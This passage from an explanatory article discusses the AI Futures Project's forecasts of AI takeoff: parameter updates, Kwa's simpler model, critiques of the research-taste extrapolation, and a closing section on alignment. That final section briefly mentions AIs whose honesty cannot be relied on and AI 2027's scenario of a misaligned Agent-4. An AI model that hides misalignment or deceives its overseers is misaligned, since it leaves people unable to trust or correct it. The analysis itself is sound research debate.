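The update made takeoff somewhat slower by adding a step the December model had left out. A company that discovers a better algorithm has to train a new model before the discovery can make its AI more capable. AI 2027 had treated this step as almost immediate. Halstead allowed for further delays of this kind by assigning a 25% chance that some unknown bottleneck makes takeoff last at least six months.

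Early results from an unpublished test of research taste pointed the other way, so Lifland raised his slope from 2.1 to 2.3 and the gap between the median and top researchers from 3.7x to 4x. If everything else in the December formula stays the same, these changes raise m by about 16%, and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last rather than 20% longer. With Kokotajlo's slope of 3.0 and the same 4x gap, each doubling takes about 10% less time than the last, which puts Kokotajlo, but not Lifland, past the threshold for a taste-only singularity.

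Overall, the forecasters' dates moved slightly earlier. Kokotajlo moved his model's date for the AC one month earlier because events seemed to be moving at about 75% of AI 2027's pace. A reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was now less than two and a half years away. Halstead's settings gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030, but he lowered this to 60% because 70% felt overconfident.

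Since August 2026, all the group's forecasts have been conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, for example without government intervention to slow it down. Earlier forecasts were ambiguous, because the group's notes implied that they allowed for slowdowns but some forecasters had assumed there wouldn't be any. Someone who expects regulation or voluntary pauses should therefore expect the milestones to arrive later than the August dates.

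### Objections to the new model

Thomas Kwa of METR objected that the December model has 33 parameters and depends too much on one of them. Changing how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets could move the AC from 2028 to 2049. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he built an alternative with eight parameters and no time horizons:

growth rate of software efficiency = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × (software efficiency)^(−β)

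Here L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People concentrate on the tasks AI can't do, so if AI does half of the tasks, the effect of human labour doubles. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute matter.

Kwa made several cautious assumptions, including that AI never automates all of the research. The median date for 99% automation is still 2032, so an early AC isn't necessary for very fast progress in the 2030s. But automating 99% of tasks, which multiplies the effect of human labour by 100, makes research only 1.6 to 5 times as fast on the same chips, given Kwa's range for α. Most of the growth in his model comes from adding chips. He also leaves out superhuman research taste and says his model shouldn't be used to forecast takeoff.

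Kwa claimed that measuring uplift would allow much tighter forecasts, but a commenter doubted this because there was so little evidence about current uplift or its trend. Six months later, the AI Futures Project made uplift its preferred method. This method avoids much of the dependence on time horizons that Kwa criticised, but its uplift estimates are mostly self-reported.

Kwa also questioned how the model extends research taste beyond the human range. In the model, a researcher three standard deviations above the median has about 3.7 times better taste, so an AI nine standard deviations above it would have about 50 times better taste. Nobody knows whether the experiments such an AI chose would be 50 times as valuable. Lifland replied that the model includes a limit on taste, so the gains eventually shrink. He also cited a survey of 12 people that suggested taste rises about as steeply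 near the top of the human range as in the middle. That survey supports the curve only within the human range, and the survey behind AI 2027's 250x has the same limitation.

Another reader argued that researchers develop taste by learning from experiments which ideas tend to work, and that these lessons become less useful as the field moves on. Taste would then not be a general ability that grows with effective compute. If so, an AI's taste would depend on how many experiments it had seen and how much it learned from each, and a shortage of chips would limit taste as well as coding. The model would then overestimate how far taste can make up for scarce chips.

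Some readers thought the recent acceleration in AI was temporary, because companies had rapidly expanded newer training methods that would soon become too expensive to expand at that pace. Lifland answered in January that he had allowed for this by using a doubling time of 5.5 months, longer than the recent trend. He later shortened it to 4.5 months, which allows for less of a slowdown.

In 2026, the group defined the AC as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A reader objected that no company will ever face this choice, so people could disagree about whether the milestone had passed. The group acknowledged this weakness but said the alternatives seemed worse.

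### What the model leaves out about alignment

The model's equations include chips, coding labour, research taste and software efficiency, but not alignment research or the time people spend checking whether AIs are trustworthy. Lifland described a separate, much simpler model of alignment to AXRP.

The new model still matters for alignment because it changes the estimated length of takeoff. If people's judgement limited the speedup of alignment research to 5x, as in the earlier example, a one-year takeoff with Kokotajlo's April settings would allow at most five years' worth of alignment research. With Lifland's slope for research taste, the 1.75-year takeoff would allow at most almost nine years' worth.

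In the August update, Halstead suggests that progress towards the AC could become "alignment bottlenecked". An AI may have the technical skill for a task but be less useful because people can't rely on its judgement or honesty. If reliability improves more slowly than technical skill, and skill can't make up for the difference, coding uplift would grow more slowly. He thinks the current uplift trend already reflects some of this effect, but he doesn't estimate how large it could become.

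Untrustworthy AIs would slow down capabilities research too, which would make AI 2027's gap between capabilities and alignment smaller. Companies would also have a commercial reason to fix the problem. But they would have much less reason to fix misalignment that didn't make the AI worse at its work, such as Agent-4's in AI 2027.

The group's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, slows down capabilities progress and pauses AI development at about the level of top human experts. During such a pause, alignment research gains on capabilities research even if AI helps it only a little. At the illustrative 4.6x used earlier, each year of a complete pause in capabilities would allow 4.6 years' worth of alignment research. The training step added in August also lets the group estimate how much policies that restrict computing power would slow AI down, but the group still has no estimate of how fast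 alignment research would go in the extra time.
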